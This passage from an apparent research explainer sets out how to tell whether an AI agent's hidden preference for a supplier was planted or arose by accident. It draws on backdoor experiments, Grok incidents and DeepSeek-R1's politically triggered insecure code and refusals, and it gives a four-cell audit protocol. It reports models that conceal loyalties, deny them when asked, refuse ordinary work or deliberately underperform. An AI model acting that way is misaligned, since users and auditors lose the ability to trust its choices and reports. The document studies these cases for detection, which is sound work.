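An odd trigger doesn't prove intent, either. In the experiment on spurious tool use, a pattern in the tasks led a model to search the web for math answers when it saw a meaningless tag. If an agent buys from C whenever a certain order code appears, the code may just have appeared with C's best offers in training.

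Better evidence would be a scoring rule that nobody can explain. Suppose the grader's code adds 0.1 to the reward whenever an order goes to C, and no design document, contract or code review mentions it. The line could still be a mistake, left over from testing the grader with C as the sample supplier. Investigators would need to find out who added it and when, whether that person hid it from reviewers, and whether they had ties to C. If the documents instead describe a bonus for a paying sponsor, the preference is deliberate, but it is a secret loyalty only if the developer keeps it from the people entitled to know.

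Lopsided shopping tasks can arise by accident, but it is much less likely that anyone would accidentally write examples teaching an agent to favor C only under one condition, to withhold the same favor from C's rivals, and to deny the preference when asked. Lamerton and Roger included counterexamples in which their model refused to help a different politician, or refused because the user's views were not extreme. A copy trained without these counterexamples activated in 19% of conversations about other politicians and 22% of those where the condition was absent, compared with at most 1% and 2.5% for the three main models. Sheshadri and colleagues collected their models' confessions, rewrote them to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the result.

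Clean records don't rule out intent, because whoever implanted a loyalty may have been able to edit them. The records may also be complete and accurate but come from a company that didn't implant the loyalty. If a business trained the compromised Phi-2 model on math problems, it could show an auditor every example and setting, and the auditor would find nothing about advertising. The supplier of the starting model would have the evidence of intent.

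## How were unexplained loyalties in deployed chatbots traced to a cause?

Outsiders have investigated several deployed chatbots that seemed to side with their owner or a government. They started with suspicious answers and had to work back to a cause, whereas Microsoft's investigation of planted memories started with suspicious text. Most of them couldn't see the model's weights, its training records or its full context. Three cases from 2025 involve Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI offers in its own app and on the social network X. A fourth involves DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

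### Why Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a contested question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes reproducing this on his first attempt with a new account. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and requested a one-word answer. The reasoning on his screen included a search limited to Musk's posts and a remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". The answer was "Israel".

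The question didn't mention Musk. Other users also saw Grok 4 check his views in fresh chats, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, so a stored memory was an unlikely cause. But the system prompt might have contained an instruction to consult Musk's views, or xAI might have trained the model to agree with him.

To check the first possibility, Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. The prompt called for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. It also allowed Grok to show the prompt to users who asked, which suggests that xAI wasn't trying to hide it. This is good evidence against an instruction about Musk, though a model can leave something out when it recites its prompt.

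Willison's best guess was that nobody had told Grok to consult Musk. The prompt identified the model as Grok 4, built by xAI, and the model had learned that Musk owns xAI. He thought this was why it often looked for Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own.

Grok's responses in other runs support this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Asked about the best type of mango, Grok made no reference to Musk, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

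A general loyalty to Musk's politics should also have appeared in Grok's answer about whom "one" should support. A model searching for its own opinion would be more sensitive to the word "you". However, each answer came from a single run of a model whose output varies, and a trained loyalty with a narrow trigger could also depend on that word.

The guess explains one test less well. The news agency AFP asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York, and Grok found no recent posts by Musk about the election. SpaceDaily reports that Grok then wrote that one candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision". Grok was judging the candidate by what it inferred Musk would want, which goes further than looking up his stated view.

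Experts disagreed about why Grok searched for Elon Musk's views before answering questions. In The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, the software architect Tim Kellogg said the behavior seemed "baked into the core of Grok", unlike earlier oddities that came from prompt changes. The computer scientist Talia Ringer thought Grok might be reading questions addressed to "you" as questions about xAI's leadership.

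Willison quotes a July 15 explanation from xAI that is close to his own. According to xAI, when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Because it could identify xAI as its maker, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to match the company's position.

If so, a prompt that named Grok's maker, knowledge of who owns that company, and a habit of searching for answers it didn't have were enough to produce this behavior without a planted loyalty. Training had supplied the knowledge and probably the habit, but that doesn't mean anyone intended the result. Only xAI could check whether training had also rewarded agreement with Musk, and it had not published a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

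### Why fixing the prompt didn't settle the cause

xAI dealt with the searches by changing the system prompt. The new text told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. One might conclude that the prompt had been at fault. But the prompt that Willison obtained had no instruction about Musk for xAI to remove. xAI added an instruction against the behavior, which can work without removing the cause, as Song and colleagues' prompts about shops did.

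xAI changed several lines at once, which was a weaker test than deleting a single line. According to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*, it also seems to have removed text that let Grok be politically incorrect and text that gave it a "fantastic" dry sense of humor. Even if one of the old lines contributed to the searches, nobody could tell which one from this change.

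xAI itself seems to have thought that the model needed work. Two days before the announcement, a developer's note in the prompt promised "a fix to the underlying model", as The Decoder reports. A change to the prompt helps only people whose sessions use that prompt. Someone who builds a product on the same model with different instructions could get the old behavior back.

It is also unclear how well the change worked. The published accounts don't give the rate of Musk searches before and after it, and a few reruns without such a search could happen by chance.

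Grok still favored Musk in other ways that autumn. Uren (2025) mentions in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that Grok insisted Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus. This may have had a different cause from the July searches, but Uren doesn't test it. Grok could praise Musk's fitness without looking up his beliefs, so an instruction not to rely on those beliefs might not prevent such praise.

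A tester with developer access could have checked xAI's explanation more directly by telling Grok 4 that another company had built it, while keeping the question and the search tool the same. If Grok then looked up that company's owner, that would strongly support the explanation. In an earlier word-association experiment, models did switch their favor to whichever company the prompt named as their maker. If Grok kept looking up Musk, a trained loyalty would become more likely, although the model might also have learned in training that it was Grok. Giving Grok's prompt and search tool to another developer's model would show whether they were enough to produce the searches.

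### The unauthorized prompt of May 2025

Two months before Grok 4, an earlier version of Grok on X began adding remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, describe a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then started discussing attacks on South African farms.

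The pattern suggested a standing instruction. A web page mainly affects answers to questions that lead an agent to it, but these remarks followed questions about sports, software and scenery. They also stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Retraining a large model takes longer than that, but a company can switch to another version about as quickly as it can edit a prompt.

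xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat prints in full, was that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it bypassed the company's code review. xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on. It didn't name the person responsible or release the text of the change, so outsiders couldn't rerun the bot with and without it.

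Grok had already told Fortune's reporters that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide claim as real. It also gave Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, what it called the "verbatim" prompt. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* warns that Grok may have invented this text, and points out that Grok also cited users' posts and press reports as evidence of tampering. A chatbot that reads speculation about itself can repeat it as if it were firsthand knowledge. xAI later confirmed that someone had changed the prompt, but did not confirm that Grok's version was genuine.

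The evidence was firmer in February 2025, when X users found an instruction in Grok's visible prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company had reverted the change at once. Users had found the instruction before xAI explained it, so they didn't have to rely on the company or the chatbot to know it existed.

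### Old instructions and a viral meme

On July 8, 2025, the day before Grok 4's release, the Grok bot on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI then explained in more detail that a software update had added outdated instructions to the bot's context, where they stayed for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

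xAI said it had used "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. It blamed three. One told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. In a thread full of hateful posts, a bot following these lines would tend to write more of the same. This account is consistent with Musk's, since the instructions could have made the bot more responsive to what users wrote.

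The lines xAI blamed had never been in the prompts it published, so outsiders could hardly have found them. Before xAI's account appeared, Willison had blamed two other lines, both from the published system prompt. Because published prompts can leave text out, they are weaker evidence of what a deployed bot reads.

xAI described the problem as independent of the underlying language model. The programmer Ian Bicking disagreed, arguing that a small change to the prompt couldn't push other companies' models into such behavior. Both could be partly right. If the posts stopped because xAI removed the instructions, this model needed them to behave that way. But another model might have read the same instructions and the same threads without praising Hitler. xAI didn't publish the results of its ablations, and Bicking didn't report running the lines on another model, so the comparison that would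 settle their disagreement is missing.

According to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out on July 8 that Grok had used one antisemitic phrase hundreds of times and that this wasn't new. If Grok had used the phrase before the update, the outdated instructions can't be the whole cause.

xAI found that when a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, the model, having none, searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme from the earlier episode and gave that as its name. The earlier bot's output had become a later model's input without any retraining. xAI instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. This stopped Grok from picking up the name that way, but the meme stayed online, where a model without the instructions could still find it.

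### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

The Grok investigations relied heavily on xAI's own account, but outsiders could test DeepSeek-R1's weights directly. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers at the security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks. They added details to the system prompt that were irrelevant to the code, such as a customer based in Tibet, and ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these details.

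In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added details. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, whereas Western models almost always complied. It often planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so it concluded that the refusals came from the weights, although mentioning Falun Gong in the prompt triggered them.

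A smaller Llama-based model trained on R1's answers behaved similarly and was often more extreme, which is further evidence that the behavior was trained in. The best comparison would be the same Llama model before that training.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that training R1 to follow the Chinese government's political line may have given names such as Falun Gong negative associations, which then affected the code R1 wrote. It says it lacks the information to confirm this. The pattern also extends beyond Beijing's opponents. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that CrowdStrike found nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. A general aversion to condemned groups would explain that more directly than loyalty to the Chinese government.

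The increase in insecure code is less certain than the refusals. Uren suspects that CrowdStrike may have picked its worst result, because it gives the 27.2% rate for one very specific scenario and no comparable rates for Taiwan or Hong Kong. Each combination produced 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, and we treat the answers as independent, the 8.2-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Among 121 combinations, chance alone would produce one or two gaps that large. However, CrowdStrike says several of the added details had statistically significant effects. An AI judge scored the code and agreed with a human about whether it was vulnerable in 91% of 85 checked answers.

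An independent attempt to reproduce the effect failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes four approaches, including the original design with 20 tasks, a simpler yes-or-no judge, and a set of 282 tasks scored by conventional software instead of an AI. None showed a noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control. In one set of programming problems, R1 began refusing only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

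This is evidence against a large, general effect, but it doesn't rule out the one CrowdStrike reported. The first approach had only 100 answers per condition, so a rise from 19% to 27.2% would be about 1.4 standard errors and easy to miss. The judge also rated about 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, which leaves less room for an increase. That high baseline suggests that the two teams were measuring different things. The replicators acknowledge that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out details they might have needed.

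*R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 political prompts that R1 censored. V3 censored about 13% of them. This suggests that much of the censorship entered during R1's own training, but the comparison exaggerates the gap between the models because the researchers chose only prompts that R1 censored.

Two teams testing the same named model can get opposite results if they use different hosts. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but those from a version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive questions about US politics, neither version stood out. The host may have changed the weights, the system prompt or the filtering, but the answers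 alone don't show which.

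## Which set of experiments would tell the two origins apart?

The arguments about Grok were hard to settle because nobody published a test of a second model on the same context. A company can run this test using the context from its own purchasing agent. The protocol below combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately, and no published study appears to have applied all of it to a preference of unknown origin.

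Lamerton and Roger came closest to running this set of experiments. They compared trained and untrained models, varied the activating condition and substituted other politicians, but they report their main activation rates only for the trained models. The BadAgent experiments covered all four cells of the comparison, but the researchers had planted the behavior themselves and didn't test a second product. Song and colleagues tested training and shop labels only in separate experiments.

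### Saving and replaying the decision

1. Record the full context of the original decision, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions in their original order, every page, every tool result and all stored memories. Record the model version and settings too.
2. Replay the decision from this record to confirm that the preference is still there.
3. Replay it with an empty memory, starting each run in a new session.
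4. Write a neutral version of the context.
5. Run the suspect and reference models on both versions, then on a third version that puts another supplier's name on the suspect page.

The record has to contain the exact text the model received. When Maier and colleagues repeated the sponsored-flight experiment, they found three implementation failures that produced no warning, and each had shifted a reported rate by tens of percentage points.

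The second step needs new runs because the company noticed supplier C only after its share came out high, so the first 100 runs may overstate the preference. Each run needs a new session because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stay consistent with it, as *Alignment Revisited* (2025) warns. If the preference disappears when the memory is empty, the stored notes are the suspected cause, so the original context keeps them and the neutral context leaves them out.

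The neutral version should repeat the request word for word, because a change in wording can change the answer. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. The models mostly said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In 26 of the categories, the most common answer was different when models named a brand than when they picked one after giving recommendations.

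The neutral page also has to keep C's price and delivery time. Song and colleagues found that when product listings left out the price, models chose the favored shop more often, apparently because they assumed it was cheap. Adding the same price to both listings lowered that shop's share by 3 to 28 points.

The task must not push the agent toward C or look like a test. Gerson and Aditya, who built more than 20 environments for studying why models misbehave, advise writing instructions with a single clear meaning, leaving out cues that suggest the behavior, and using realistic situations. In one of their environments, a document told DeepSeek R1 that it would lose its chance of deployment if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. The model scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, which looked like self-preservation. When the researchers made clear what the user wanted, the rate fell to 4.2%,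 so the model had apparently read the original wording as a request to do badly.

For the paper order, the company should say plainly what to buy, without mentioning bias, awards or C. Five identically worded offers could reveal that this is a test, so the company can randomly vary details of the pages that don't matter, such as layout.

Replaying a saved context tests only the final choice, so it would miss a trained habit of searching for C by name. The company should also have both models do the whole task, using the same saved copy of the web, and count how often each one searches for C. It should also check that the models read any pages. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search, the model answered the brand questions in all 42 categories without searching.

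### Four cells and three effects

The four choice rates give three effects:

input effect in the reference model = P(reference, original) − P(reference, neutral)

model effect in the neutral context = P(suspect, neutral) − P(reference, neutral)

interaction = [P(suspect, original) − P(suspect, neutral)] − [P(reference, original) − P(reference, neutral)]

Suppose the company runs each cell 200 times and gets these invented results:

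| | Original context | Neutral context |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Reference model | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The input effect is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, the model effect is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02, and the interaction is 0.48 − 0.04 = 0.44. Adding all three to the reference model's neutral rate of 0.20 gives 0.70, which is C's full share in the original context.

Each rate p from n runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variance of the interaction is the sum of all four. Its standard error is

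√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.22 × 0.78 + 0.24 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 200] ≈ 0.06.

The interaction is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% range of about 0.32 to 0.56. The other two effects have standard errors of about 0.04 and could easily be zero. This points to a trigger on the page. If the reference model had chosen C in 66% of the original runs instead of 24%, the interaction would have been only 0.02, and the page itself would have been the likely cause.

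The interaction can be misleading when the two models start from very different rates. Suppose the page doubles the odds of choosing C in both models. A model that starts at 50% rises by 17 points, and one that starts at 5% rises by less than 5. The interaction is then 12 points, even though the effect on the odds was the same. The company should repeat the calculation with odds. In the main example, the page multiplies the suspect model's odds by 8.3 and the reference model's by 1.3, so the conclusion holds. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports the same kind of check on shopping experiments with 17 models.

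### Another supplier's name on the same page

As in the mock marketplaces, a large interaction could also mean that the suspect model is easier to sway in general. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested models on planted web content, such as a claim that a supplement controls blood sugar. The models never endorsed the target without the planted content. When it was present, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the target 25% to 34% of the time on average, and MiniMax M2.7 did so 6% to 17% of the time. With Gemini as the suspect and MiniMax as the reference, the interaction would be 14 to 21 percentage points.

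Ordinary training can create such a difference between two versions of one model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that pretrained models in five families already treat claims in their context as evidence. Later training makes them hold their answers more firmly, but also makes them give up an answer when the user objects. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The ten early components that did most to carry a stated opinion had more than twice the effect after that training.

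To control for this, the company swaps C's name with that of supplier D, a brand with similar fame, prices and reputation. The page with the award now describes D, and C gets D's plain page. The swap has to include the web addresses, because Song and colleagues found that in nine of eleven models, showing the address alone produced over 80% of the effect of showing a product's source.

The company should count orders for both suppliers. The figures below are invented and refer to the suspect model.

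| Supplier chosen | The model is easier to persuade | The phrase triggers loyalty to C on any page | The phrase triggers loyalty only next to C's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7.5% | 70% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 7.5% | 20% |

The reference model also has to read the exchanged pages. Suppose D's share rises from 0.21 to 0.66 in the suspect model and from 0.20 to 0.23 in the reference. D's interaction is then 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42, almost the same as C's 0.44. In that case, training has made the suspect model easier to persuade without giving it a preference for C. If D's interaction is instead close to zero, most of the 0.44 is specific to C. The difference between the two interactions has a standard error of about 0.09, and the two extra cells bring the total to 1,200 runs.

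A matched brand can resemble C too closely. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model without counterexamples, it also favored some other politicians, mostly ones from a similar political group. If a loyalty to C spreads to similar suppliers in the same way, the model will favor D too, and the result will look like general persuadability. Testing a second supplier that has less in common with C would help reveal this.

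### What each pattern suggests

| Input effect in reference | Model effect in neutral context | Interaction | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Large | Near zero | Training; ordinary familiarity with C is possible |
| Large | Near zero | Near zero | The page, which sways both models |
| Near zero | Near zero | Large for C, near zero for D | A trained response to C that the page triggers |
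| Small | Near zero | Large for both C and D | Training that made the model easier to persuade |
| Large | Large | Near zero | Training and the page, each adding its own share |
| Large | Large | Clearly negative | Training and the page, either of which is nearly enough alone |
| Near zero, all rates high | Near zero | Near zero | Something both models share, or material left in the neutral context |
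| Near zero, all rates about 20% | Near zero | Near zero | No preference to explain; the record may be incomplete, or the model may have changed |

Ordinary training can create a trigger, as in the spurious tool use experiment, so the third row doesn't mean that someone planted one. Yang and colleagues suspect that agents become more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. If so, a capable agent could show this pattern more often than a weaker reference model without having any loyalty.

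### How many runs are enough

To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs roughly

runs per cell = 7.84 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells) / interaction².

If the other three rates are near 20%, 200 runs per cell are enough to detect an interaction of about 17 points. Detecting an interaction of 10 points would take about 540 runs per cell. In the example, 30 runs per cell would have been enough to detect the 44-point interaction.

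This assumes that the runs are independent, but answers to the same request tend to resemble one another. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a correction from survey research, which multiplies the variance by

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of runs per request and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same request. Suppose ρ is 0.2. If the 200 runs consist of 4 requests with 50 runs each, the standard error in the example rises from 0.06 to 0.20. With 50 requests and 4 runs each, it rises only to 0.08. About 50 separate requests is also a common minimum for the usual methods of correcting for such groups.

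The requests can differ in quantity, paper size and delivery date, but the suspect page should stay exactly the same because rewording it could disable a trigger. If the company uses the same 50 requests in every cell, it can calculate the interaction for each request and base the standard error on how much those 50 values vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and grouped comparisons between two models.

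If the company tests ten harmless pages this way, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies a standard correction to every comparison made, including those a tester might prefer not to report. With ten pages, the strongest result must then be significant at the 0.5% level instead of the 5% level.

### Choosing the reference model

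An earlier checkpoint of the suspect model is usually the closest match, but only the developer is likely to have one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that when someone adapts an open model, the original is often public. Anyone can then use it as the reference. Either choice shows what the later training changed but misses any preference that was already there. A copy of the suspect model with further training is a poor substitute, because that training may not remove the preference. Matsuoka notes that in the BadAgent experiments, the planted behavior generally still worked more than 90% of the time after later training on clean data.

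Using an earlier checkpoint as the reference can also make an ordinary change in preference look suspicious. Parikh followed three open models through their training stages and had each choose between a market leader and the brand that most models pick. The DPO stage, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, raised the share of the commonly picked brand by 11, 16 and 24 points, but the data contained almost no brand advice. In 260,000 pairs used for one family of models, the better answer named a commonly picked brand three times. If the company's reference checkpoint came from before this stage, it would measure a model effect of up to 24 points that nobody had planned.

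Parikh suspects the preference comes from the AI models that judge which answers are better. One of the three models had a single judge, GPT-4o, and that model's picks moved 8 points toward the brands GPT-4o recommends. The current GPT-4o may differ from the version that did the judging.

Using another developer's model has the opposite problem, because that model may have the same preference. Developers train on much of the same web text, and some use each other's models as judges. When Parikh asked for recommendations, the most common brand in a category made up 60% to 69% of the answers across all 102 models. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each included their favorite brand in 70% to 76% of their top-five lists. If both models prefer C, the model effect will be near zero.

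Another developer's model is much less likely to share an implanted loyalty, so *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* proposes having models from different companies check one another. The post makes exceptions for a principal who compromises every leading company and a developer so far ahead that no comparable model exists. Comparing developers' models reveals a preference in Parikh's results. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models named it in 15%. Google's models showed no such favoritism for Google's search engine and browser, which they recommended less often than other models did.

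The company learns most by comparing the suspect model with both the earlier checkpoint and other developers' models. If the checkpoint lacks the preference but several of the other models have it, later training probably gave the suspect model a common preference. A preference that appears in neither is more unusual and deserves an investigation.

The reference model must also be able to do the task. A model that finishes only half its orders and gives half of those to C would have a choice rate of 25%, which looks almost neutral. The company should report how many runs each model finished, along with C's share of the finished orders.

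### Keeping the model version fixed

A model can change during an experiment. Blankenstein and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek's choices among some tools varied unusually widely between runs. They had used a general address that always serves the latest version, and the company had updated the model without notice before one of the later runs. When they repeated all the runs on a single version, the unusual variation disappeared.

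Such an update could create a false result in the four-cell comparison. If the company ran the original context on Monday and the neutral one on Friday, a change in the model between those days would look like an effect of the page. The company should request a dated version of the model and run trials from all the cells in random order, so that an unannounced change affects every cell about equally.

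A version label doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes in a model used through a developer interface (API). Users send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the probabilities the model gives to the most likely tokens. These fluctuate a little even when the model stays the same, so users test whether the averages from two periods differ by more than chance would produce. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training, although it had more trouble with a common lightweight training technique.

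Researchers checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply. The check can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the equipment running it. It also needs probabilities that only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned. Where it works, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also develops a test for users with no special access.

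### With only API access

A company that can reach the suspect model only through an API can still run most of the protocol. It controls the request, the pages and the tool descriptions, so it can test the original, neutral and exchanged contexts. It can use other developers' models and any older version of the suspect model that the provider still offers as references.

An older version of the model may be an unreliable baseline, because successive models often share training data. Song and colleagues also found that newer Qwen and Llama models preferred particular sites more strongly than older ones did, so an ordinary preference could be mistaken for a new loyalty.

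The company can also compare two versions without first suspecting a supplier. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses language models to describe how two models' answers differ, and it found undocumented differences between preview and stable releases of Gemini. But the method missed a trained assumption that the user was female, because the assumption rarely affected answers to the test's 1,000 general prompts. A purchasing preference could be missed in the same way, so the company should compare the versions on purchase requests.

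Through an API, the company can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of anything the provider adds to the input. A hidden system message that favors C would look like a model effect, or like an interaction if it applied only to certain pages. If the weights are public, the company can run the model on its own machines and see whether the effect remains. If the model is closed, the company has to ask the developer to repeat the runs without any added messages and on earlier checkpoints.
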